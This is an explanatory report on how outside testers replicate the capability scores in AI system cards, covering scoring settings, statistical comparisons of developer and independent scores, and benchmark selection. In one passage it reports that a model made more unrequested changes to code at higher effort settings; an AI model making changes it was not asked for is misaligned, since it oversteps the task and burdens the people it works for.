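# Independent replication of the capability scores in frontier AI system cards

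## What system cards report and who checks the numbers

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its test results and assess its risks. Many of the results are scores on benchmarks, which compare models using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Anyone with access to the model and the tasks can rerun a benchmark to check the score, and research groups, companies and government institutes regularly do. System cards also contain conclusions about dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, but these conclusions rest partly on tests that outsiders cannot run.

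Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has both kinds of content. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has looser safeguards, for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the 5.2 versions. About forty pages of the September card deal with general capabilities. The 5.1 model scored 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software projects, and 60.9% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists. Most of the capability scores in the card are developer-reported, meaning that the company that made the model also measured them. A few are independent, such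 as the score from the coding-tool company Cursor, which ran its own CursorBench.

System cards also cover capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model and concluded that it does not reach CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same two conclusions about that model.

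Part of the evidence on CB-2 comes from two tests that Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with a measured score for each, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 people since 2018. The sequences and objectives are unpublished, so nobody else can repeat the test. This makes it an undisclosed evaluation, meaning a test whose tasks, settings or full results the developer does not publish. Tasks that have never been public are unlikely to have leaked into the model's training data (a problem researchers call contamination), and Anthropic cites this as grounds for confidence in the results.

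Even an outsider who had the sequences could not derive Anthropic's conclusion from the scores alone. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark for "notable capability" on both Dyno tests. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2, mainly because experts who worked with the model found few novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only a specialist would catch. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newer model falls short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. For the threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic relies heavily on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of research speed. It removed many of those measures from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026).

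Developers sometimes conclude that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, puts the model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI takes this to mean that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

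### How a score comes about

A score in a system card depends on many choices, starting with which version of the model to test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that a model does by typing commands, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two have identical weights (the numbers that training produces), so Fable's safeguards probably account for most of the five-point difference. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, Anthropic gave Fable a zero on every task that triggered the safeguards.

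Anthropic also modified some of the benchmarks it ran. It dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. It used 1,000 of the 17,900 files in BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, and had experts correct 31 of the 71 physics problems in CritPt. Each decision seems defensible, but someone who runs the full published benchmark is running a somewhat different test. Tests can also change after a card comes out. In late September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card about updated versions of some alignment evaluations.

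A harness, the software that feeds in the tasks and scores the answers, gives the model each task inside a prompt. Small errors in the prompt can matter. The official BenchCAD prompt contained a typo that swapped all four camera positions in the pictures. Anthropic corrected it, and the benchmark's maintainers have since adopted the fix. For tasks that require acting as well as answering, the model also needs a scaffold, the software that lets it work as an agent, with its tools, prompts and limits. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs used a stripped-down mode of Claude Code, its own coding agent. Tools alone doubled Fable 5.1's score on a chart-reading test.

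The tester also has to decide how long the model may work. Anthropic mostly used the maximum "effort" setting, with a cap of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question on Humanity's Last Exam and 500 actions per task on OSWorld. It removed the six-hour limit from ProgramBench. More effort usually helps, but on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because it made more unrequested changes at higher settings. The card's headline figure for FrontierCode is the medium-effort score. Researchers call this process of getting a model to perform as well as it can "elicitation."

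Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers repeat the tasks and average the results. For Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, Anthropic ran each task 15 times, or 990 trials in all. The simplest formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of trials. With p = 0.558 and n = 990, this gives 1.6 percentage points, the bottom of the 1.6-to-2-point range that Anthropic reports. That figure seems to describe how much the score would vary if someone ran the same 66 tasks again. A different set of 66 tasks could change the score more. On the related Terminal-Bench-Science, a given model's success rate is either at least 80% or at most 20% on two-thirds of the 70 tasks. Anthropic puts the standard error on that benchmark at 3.5 to 4.5 points and attributes most of it to the tasks.

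Finally, scores depend on the judge and the scoring rule. Terminal-Bench uses automatic checks, but many benchmarks with open-ended answers use another AI model as the judge. On DRACO, a test of research reports, changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems, according to its creators. Fable 5.1's runs on OSWorld earned 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when a task counted only if the model completed every part of it.

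### Exact reruns, replications and new tests

In a replication, an outside party runs the same benchmark on the same model as the developer, with settings it chooses. If it chooses the developer's settings, the replication is also an exact rerun. Every replication produces a matched pair, which consists of the developer-reported score and the independent score.

An exact rerun shows whether the developer's procedure produces the reported score. If the two scores differ by more than chance allows, somebody made a mistake, or the model or some unstated setting was different. The public Terminal-Bench leaderboard comes close to an exact rerun for two earlier Claude models, since it also used Claude Code, and Anthropic notes that its figures agree with the leaderboard's to within noise. But an exact rerun repeats every flaw in the original, so the scores can match even when both are too high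 because the answers were in the training data or the judge was too lenient.

A failed replication is harder to interpret when it used different settings. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The research organization Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are). Such a mismatch is therefore fairly weak evidence that a developer did anything wrong. A match under different settings supports the reported score more strongly than a match from an exact rerun, because it shows that the score held when the settings changed.

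Testers can also write a new test of the same ability. The most useful kind is a held-out test, whose tasks the testers have kept from developers and off the public web. If a model does well on a famous coding benchmark but poorly on new coding problems of similar difficulty, contamination or narrow training on the benchmark becomes a plausible explanation, and neither kind of rerun would have revealed it. A new test cannot confirm a particular percentage, because there is no reason for 81.2% on one set of tasks to correspond to 81.2% on another. At most, testers can compare the ranking of models or the size of the gaps between them.

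In practice it takes some care to tell a replication from a new test, because the names overlap. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an overall index, which it describes in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Several have close relatives in the Fable 5.1 card:

- Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 have the same number of tasks in both places and the same kind of pass-or-fail scoring, so they give usable matched pairs.
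- GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has the same 100 tasks, but Artificial Analysis gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. Anthropic reports the average share of criteria met (85.4% without tools).
- Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, where Anthropic uses the full 2,500 of Humanity's Last Exam.
- FrontierCode is at version 2.0 in the index and version 1.1 in the card.

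A reader who set the two GDP.pdf figures side by side would find a large gap that meant nothing.

### Who runs the tests

Epoch AI does two different things on its benchmarking site. It runs some benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, and it collects results on others from official leaderboards and primary sources. Only the first group can serve as Epoch AI's own replications. For those it uses the same documented settings across models, repeats most tests 8 or 16 times depending on the benchmark, and publishes logs in which anyone can read the model's answers, though for FrontierMath the logs cover just ten public questions. It can test only models that it can get access to, which rules out those that a developer uses purely in-house. Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of the work, alongside dedicated grants and commissions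 for particular benchmarks. (OpenAI commissioned the original FrontierMath problems, so the funding is not always at arm's length from the companies under test.)

Artificial Analysis, a commercial firm that sells data and benchmarking services, runs its own tests and keeps five of the nine in its index private. Its page on the newest Anthropic model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gives some idea of what replication costs. The model produced 275 million output tokens on the index, which comes to $11,000 at the list price of $40 per million, before counting 28.3 billion input tokens. The cost is presumably one reason the company runs each Terminal-Bench task three times rather than fifteen.

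The company Vals AI runs all of its own evaluations and writes many of the benchmarks, according to its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. It concentrates on paid work in fields such as finance and software, so much of its output consists of new tests rather than replications. Some of its projects involve the companies it tests. For example, four search providers are partners in its benchmark of web search tools, although Vals AI runs the comparison and keeps the test set private.

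Academic groups did much of the early replication work. Stanford's HELM project (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which began in 2022 as university research, ran many models on the same tasks with the same prompts. In 2024 Yifan Mai and Percy Liang applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects for which nearly every developer then reported a score. Developers' scores were hard to compare because they used different prompts and did not always publish them. Mai and Liang gave every model the same simple prompts, released the prompts and the models' answers, and listed the resulting scores beside the developers' own. Later replicators work in much the same way, although the models tested in 2024 are long obsolete and even MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, is now on Artificial Analysis's list of legacy evaluations.

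Two government bodies also run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both can test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. They focus more on dangerous capabilities and security than on checking every score in a system card, but UK AISI has helped with such checks by writing Inspect, the open-source harness that Epoch AI uses.

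People who have looked at the resulting comparisons draw different conclusions. Some think published scores largely hold up, because outsiders who use similar settings mostly get similar numbers. Others think the scores are too high, because developers choose favorable settings or heavily used tasks, and scores drop when someone else chooses them. Still others think outsiders cannot check most published scores at all, because they lack the settings, the tasks or the same model. Whichever view is closest to the truth, it is still unclear how much a company's accurate reporting of its SWE-bench score supports its claims about undisclosed evaluations such as those for CB-2.

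## The view that published scores largely hold up

The main evidence that published scores hold up comes from Epoch AI, which compared developer-reported and independent scores on GPQA Diamond for eight developers and found no significant difference for any of them. It concluded that developers rarely overstate their results systematically. The study is small, but it includes enough numbers to redo the statistics. Redoing them strengthens the case against large inflation on this benchmark but somewhat weakens the case that there is none.

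### Eight matched pairs

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI took each developer's best performer among the models released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself. It collected most of the reported scores from the developers' papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed.

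The study applies a z-test to each pair of scores, dividing the gap between them by a standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. By convention, a gap is "significant" if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, since chance produces gaps that large only 5% of the time.

| Developer | Model | Reported (%) | Independent (%) | Standard error | Gap |
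|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

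No gap comes close to the threshold. The largest gaps, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, are each exactly one standard error, and chance would produce gaps at least that large about a third of the time. Epoch AI also considered whether developers had inflated scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, and found no sign that they had.

The agreement is more informative because Epoch AI did not copy the developers' settings. It used the same kind of prompt for every model, asking for reasoning before the answer, with no system prompt and the default temperature. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a later Epoch AI newsletter post, repeats that developers' GPQA scores match independent runs, even though nearly every tester words the prompt differently. CAISI has also reproduced developers' GPQA scores.

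### What one comparison can detect

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too weak to detect one. Suppose a developer's score were 5 points too high, which is about the average inflation that some critics estimate. With a standard error of 2.6 points, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the measured gap has to exceed 1.96 × 2.6 = 5.1 points to count as significant. Chance is as likely to push the measured gap above 5 as below it, so the gap would exceed 5.1 slightly less than half the time. This probability is called the power of the test. Statisticians usually aim for 80%, which here would require a true gap of about 2.8 × 2.6 = 7.3 points.

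The test's power varies between the eight models. For Grok 4, with an error of 2.0 points, it would detect a true 5-point gap about 70% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, with errors of 3.2 points, it would do so only about 35% of the time. The result for any one developer is therefore weak evidence. For example, the study does not establish that Anthropic's GPQA score for Opus 4.1 was accurate to within a couple of points.

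The eight results are much more informative together. If every developer had inflated its score by 5 points, the chance that all eight tests would miss it is about 0.4%, assuming the tests are independent. Counting significant results also discards information, because it treats a gap of 0.2 points the same as a gap of 5 points.

### Pooling the gaps

A better approach is to average the gaps. They sum to 5.3 points, so the mean is 0.66 points in the developers' favor. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by the number of pairs:

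√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7² + 2.7²) / 8 = 0.96

The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −1.2 to 2.5 points. An average inflation of 5 points is very unlikely for these models on this benchmark, because it would be 4.5 standard errors from the measured mean. Weighting the comparisons by precision barely changes the mean.

Mistral's pair arguably doesn't belong in the calculation, since Mistral did not measure the "reported" score. The pair also has the largest negative gap, which pulls the average down. Without it, the mean rises to 1.14 points, with a standard error of 1.02 and an interval from −0.9 to 3.1. An inflation of 5 points is still 3.8 standard errors above that mean, but an average inflation of 2 points is well within the interval with or without Mistral.

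### Why the errors are probably too large

These calculations use the standard errors as given in the table. Those errors are probably too large for this purpose because both sides used the same questions.

Epoch AI follows a method that Miller (2024) set out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions, so the error covers both the luck of the draw and the randomness in the model's answers. If there are n questions and the model answers each one K times, the squared standard error is

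SE² = (V_q + V_a / K) / n

where V_q is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and V_a is the average variance between its answers to a single question. Repeated runs reduce the second term but do nothing to the first.

The first term matters if someone wants to know how good the model is at graduate-level science in general. It does not matter for a replication. If the 198 questions happen to be easy for GPT-5, they are easy for GPT-5 whether OpenAI or Epoch AI asks them, and the luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The squared error of the gap is then just V_a × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂) / n, where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs on each side. (This also takes care of a worry about pooling. All eight models faced the same questions, so their scores share some luck, but the gaps do not.)

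GPT-5 shows how much difference this can make. For a model that gets 84.5% of 198 questions right, a single run has a standard error of 2.6 points. Epoch AI reported 2.2 points. If it did its usual 16 runs, these figures imply that randomness in the answers contributes about 1.4 points to the error of a single run, and the draw of questions about 2.2. The z-test used an error of 2.2 points for the gap, but the right figure is about 0.5 if OpenAI also averaged 16 runs, or about 1.4 if it ran the test only once.

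By the same reasoning, a replication can be much more precise than a comparison between two models. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited repetition would leave it at 6.6, because different questions are hard for each model. If two testers ran the same model instead, ten answers per question from each would reduce it to 3.6 points under the same assumptions, and more repetition would keep reducing it.

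Epoch AI's error estimates are not always so far off. The z-test treats the developer's score as if it had no random error, which partly offsets the overstatement when the developer ran the test only once. The errors for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about what a single run would give, so Epoch AI may not have repeated those tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when each model answers every question once, the error of the difference between their scores is usually about the same as the error of one model's score. The statistical model behind that finding gives the same result for one model tested twice, so if both Epoch AI and the developer did a single run, the errors in the table are about right.

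If the errors in the table were correct, the gaps should have a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points. It is actually 1.6, or 1.0 without Mistral. Eight numbers can be this close together by luck, but it seems more likely that the errors are overstated.

If the pooled calculation uses this observed spread instead of the reported errors, the mean gap across all eight pairs is 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.6, which is compatible with no inflation. Without Mistral, the mean gap is 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% interval, widened because only seven pairs remain, then runs from 0.2 to 2.1 and excludes zero. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores reported a higher number than Epoch AI measured.

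The best guess from this study is that developers' GPQA scores ran about one point high, or about two questions out of 198. The evidence is thin, because it comes from seven numbers and depends on leaving one pair out. A developer could gain one point by trying a few prompts and publishing the best result. "No significant difference" is therefore a slightly generous summary, although a one-point gap would rarely change anyone's view of a model.

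### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet discrepancy

The known exception is the 10-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap is more than three standard errors, which would occur by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. The study of eight developers does not include this model because it covers only one model from each developer, and Anthropic's is Claude Opus 4.1.

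Adding it as a ninth pair raises the mean gap from 0.7 to 1.7 points, with a standard error of 0.9. One model more than doubles the mean, so the pooled result depends quite heavily on which models are included. The 1.7 figure isn't a better estimate, because Epoch AI singled out this discrepancy as an example of disagreement, and including a case because its gap is large biases the mean upward. Even with the ninth pair, the mean is more than three standard errors below 5 points.

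Epoch AI's explanation that the settings differed is plausible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predates Anthropic's models that reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI notes that prompts used to matter more on simple benchmarks than they do for modern reasoning models. Strict scoring can also lower an independent score. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and a few older models scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond as a result, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The lower of two scores is therefore not necessarily more accurate, though there is no evidence that formatting hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

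Even if settings explain the gap, it is unclear whether the published score was fair. If Anthropic used an ordinary prompt that happened to suit its model, the score was a fair measure of what the model could do. But a critic could reasonably call the 10-point gap inflation if Anthropic tried many prompts and published the best score.

### Do models do better on the tests that developers report?

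Matched pairs cannot show whether a model was trained narrowly for a benchmark or whether its developer published only the benchmarks on which it does well.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of both. The authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind, whose own reporting was among the practices at issue, paid for the work. Their method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale by fitting the equation

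score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting the equation to many scores at once estimates each model's capability, even when different models were evaluated on different benchmarks.

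To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. This left nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and the computer-use test OSWorld, and ten unreported ones. They excluded GPQA Diamond, which dates from 2023, so the result adds to the evidence from the matched pairs instead of repeating it. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. If developers were gaming the tests they report, models should look more capable on those tests.

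Estimated capability was slightly higher on the reported benchmarks, by 0.12 units, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier. To see whether this could be chance, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the difference each time. The scale needs one benchmark as a fixed reference point, so they repeated the analysis with 20 different reference benchmarks. The p-values (the share of random splits that gave a difference at least as large as the real one) averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so none was below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

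This is fairly weak evidence against widespread gaming, because with only 19 benchmarks, random splits produce quite large differences. Judging from the p-values, a difference had to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or about four to six months of progress, to count as significant. The test could easily have missed a smaller effect, and the difference it found was in the direction critics would predict.

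The labels are also crude. A benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if any of the eight developers had ever published a score on it, but publishing a score does not show that anyone trained for the benchmark. A developer could also have trained for a benchmark without reporting a score. Either kind of mislabeling would tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

### Later models and other benchmarks

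Epoch AI acknowledges that its matched pairs cover one model per developer and one benchmark, and may not generalize. The choice of model could affect the results in either direction. Developers have reason to report their best model's score carefully because that model gets the most scrutiny, but they also gain the most from a high score on it.

Independent scores can also easily match published ones on GPQA Diamond, because the model needs no tools or scaffold and the scorer only has to read the letter of the chosen answer. This leaves a developer relatively few choices that it could make in its own favor.

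Another problem is that the benchmark barely distinguishes between the best models now. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45% on September 1, 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. If a model really gets 95% of the questions right, its developer can't overstate its score by more than 5 points.

The available scores for newer models continue to agree with the developers' figures. According to LLM Reference's *GPQA* page, which collects results from several sources, Epoch AI measured Kimi K3 at 93.1% in July 2026, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Its developer, Moonshot, had reported 93.5%. Both figures are for the model's maximum reasoning effort. At low effort, Epoch AI got 84.9%, so a tester who overlooked the setting would have found a gap of more than 8 points.

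Evidence from other benchmarks is scarcer. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a larger set of results, uses 59 benchmarks, but Epoch AI runs only 13 of them itself, counting old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. Published and independent scores do not agree on one of those 13, SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to work as an agent to carry out 500 repairs to real Python software.

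*Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (gu-log blog post, 2026) relays figures that Epoch AI announced in February. GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's run, against the 76.3% that OpenAI reported. GPT-5.2 scored 74%, also below OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for a score of 68%. The gap for GPT-5.1 is nearly four standard errors, which is a clear failure to replicate by the same z-test that showed no significant difference on GPQA Diamond.

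The 16 missing tasks cannot explain the gap. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page estimates that leaving them out changes a typical score by about 0.1 points, and by at most 3.2 points. gu-log attributes the gap to the scaffold. There is some reason to think that independent scores on this benchmark can be too low. Models' scores rose significantly when Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits that month, so at least part of any earlier shortfall came from its own setup. Someone who holds that published scores are accurate can therefore still defend OpenAI's 76.3%, but on coding benchmarks they have to argue that the independent score is wrong.

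## The view that published scores run high

Critics of published scores have two complaints. Some think that developers report higher scores than anyone else would get on the same tests. Others accept the scores but think they overstate the model's ability, either because the developer chose favorable tests or because the training data included the answers. Outsiders do get lower scores on some benchmarks, mainly ones that require the model to write software. The second complaint has better support, and rerunning the same benchmarks cannot settle it.

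### Donahue's 194 matched pairs

*Close, But How Close?* (2026) draws on far more data than Epoch AI's study of eight models. Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), compared 194 matched pairs of developer and independent scores on 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The excess did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

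Donahue combined three collections of scores. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 scores it had measured itself. LLM Stats, a site that gathers figures from developers' papers and announcements, supplied 2,315. Epoch AI's database added 353, about half of them developer-reported. The collections often use different names for the same model or benchmark, so most of the work was matching them. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model sorted each company's model names into groups and gave every match a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score was below 0.85, the language model tried three more times at rising temperatures, and the match was kept only if all three attempts agreed. Benchmark names went through the same process.

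Each pair was then graded gold if the model, benchmark and method matched, silver if one of these was uncertain, or bronze if the methods were known to differ. It isn't clear how many of the 194 pairs are bronze. SPAR describes all 194 as having passed all three checks, but its rules discard a pair only if the model or benchmark differs, so pairs with different methods would remain.

The width of the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 points, so the individual gaps must have a standard deviation of about 0.78 × √194, or 11 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of perhaps 3 points. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between pairs, such as settings, model versions or wrong matches, and the inflation is not a uniform five points. If three-quarters of the pairs agreed exactly and the rest had gaps of 20 points, the mean gap would also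 be 5 points. Donahue describes the distribution as skewed toward large positive gaps, which fits such a mixture.

The interval is probably too narrow as well. Gaps on the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, so 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks contain less information than 194 unrelated pairs would. If the correlation within a benchmark were 0.2 and the calculation ignored it, the correct interval would run from about 2.2 to 7.8, which is still above zero.

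Mismatched reasoning modes could account for some of the large gaps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report, puts V4 Pro at 90.1% on GPQA Diamond at maximum effort and 72.9% with reasoning switched off. Comparing one side's maximum-effort score with the other side's score without reasoning would show a 17-point gap even if both sides reported honestly. Donahue audited the study's methods and listed 27 problems. One of the most serious was a bias toward reasoning variants when a model comes in several versions. This could raise or lower the average, depending on which version each side tested.

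The project's pages also give different figures. The results page lists 447 models, 291 benchmarks and a p-value of 0.29 for the difference between US and Chinese developers. Donahue gives 449, 350 and 0.13 on the page that describes the project. The figures may come from different dates, and neither p-value is significant. The example of a matched pair contains a stranger error. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average, but the average is 25 times larger.

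The study found no difference between countries, but it could have missed one of a few points. Even if the pairs split evenly between US and Chinese models, a spread of 11 points would give the difference a standard error of about 1.6 points. The true difference would then have to be about 4.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Donahue's study is decent evidence that published scores are too high more often than too low, but it doesn't reliably show how far off they are on any particular benchmark.

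### Large gaps on coding tests, almost none on GPQA

Published scores could run five points high on average, despite Epoch AI's near-zero gap on GPQA Diamond, if the gaps on other benchmarks are much larger. CAISI's evaluations of three Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) suggest that the gaps are larger. These evaluations have the advantage that a single tester ran all the benchmarks.

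| Model | Benchmark | Reported (%) | CAISI (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 90.4 | −0.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | GPQA Diamond | 91.2 | 91.4 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 84.5 | 83.8 | +0.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 84.6 | 89.3 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 73.6 | +7.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 56.2 | +15.1 |

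The reported scores for V4 Pro come from DeepSeek's technical report. Those for Kimi K2 Thinking come from Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* and the model card in NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*. The reported GLM-5.2 score comes from a competitor's publication, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

The gaps between published and independent scores average less than a tenth of a point on GPQA and 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to Python software. On MMLU-Pro, CAISI got a higher score for Kimi K2 Thinking than the model card reports, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of inflation. The mean of all six gaps is 2.9 points, but it falls to −1.1 without the two SWE-bench rows. Donahue's 5.0 presumably also depends on the mix of benchmarks.

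The SWE-bench gaps are too large to be chance. CAISI gives a standard error of 2.8 points for V4 Pro, so the 7-point gap is 2.5 standard errors. But the gaps don't show that the developers exaggerated, since CAISI warns that its own scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token limits. Lambert and Brand (2025) had already raised this problem in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, about CAISI's evaluation of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.1. They found CAISI's scores close to DeepSeek's on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but far too low on SWE-bench Verified.

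Gaps of this size can change how models rank when their scores come from different testers. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and measured it at 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, behind GPT-5 at 63.0% and Claude Opus 4 at 66.7%. Moonshot's own score for Kimi, 71.3%, would put it ahead of both. CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

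### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI also looked at which tests DeepSeek had chosen for V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented cloud hardware in April with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to rule out errors in its own setup. It then concluded from a wider set of tests that V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the US frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI read DeepSeek's own results as placing the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old.

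CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
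| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

Two of these are held-out tests. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published the tasks. In each task, the model gets a working command-line program in one programming language and must rewrite it in another, and hidden test cases check the result. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, CAISI used a version that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps off the web, although a few outside parties may have seen it.

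The table shows how much the choice of tests can affect a comparison, even if every score is right. Across all nine tests, V4 Pro was 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 on average. On its best five it was 1.8 points ahead, and on the other four it was 13 points behind. If V4 Pro's developer published only the best five and a rival published only the other four, an exact rerun would confirm every score in both tables.

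CAISI committed to its suite of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop a test because V4 Pro did well on it. It was less careful in presenting the findings, since one panel of its comparison chart shows only tests from the suite on which V4 Pro lags, though the 8-month estimate uses the whole suite.

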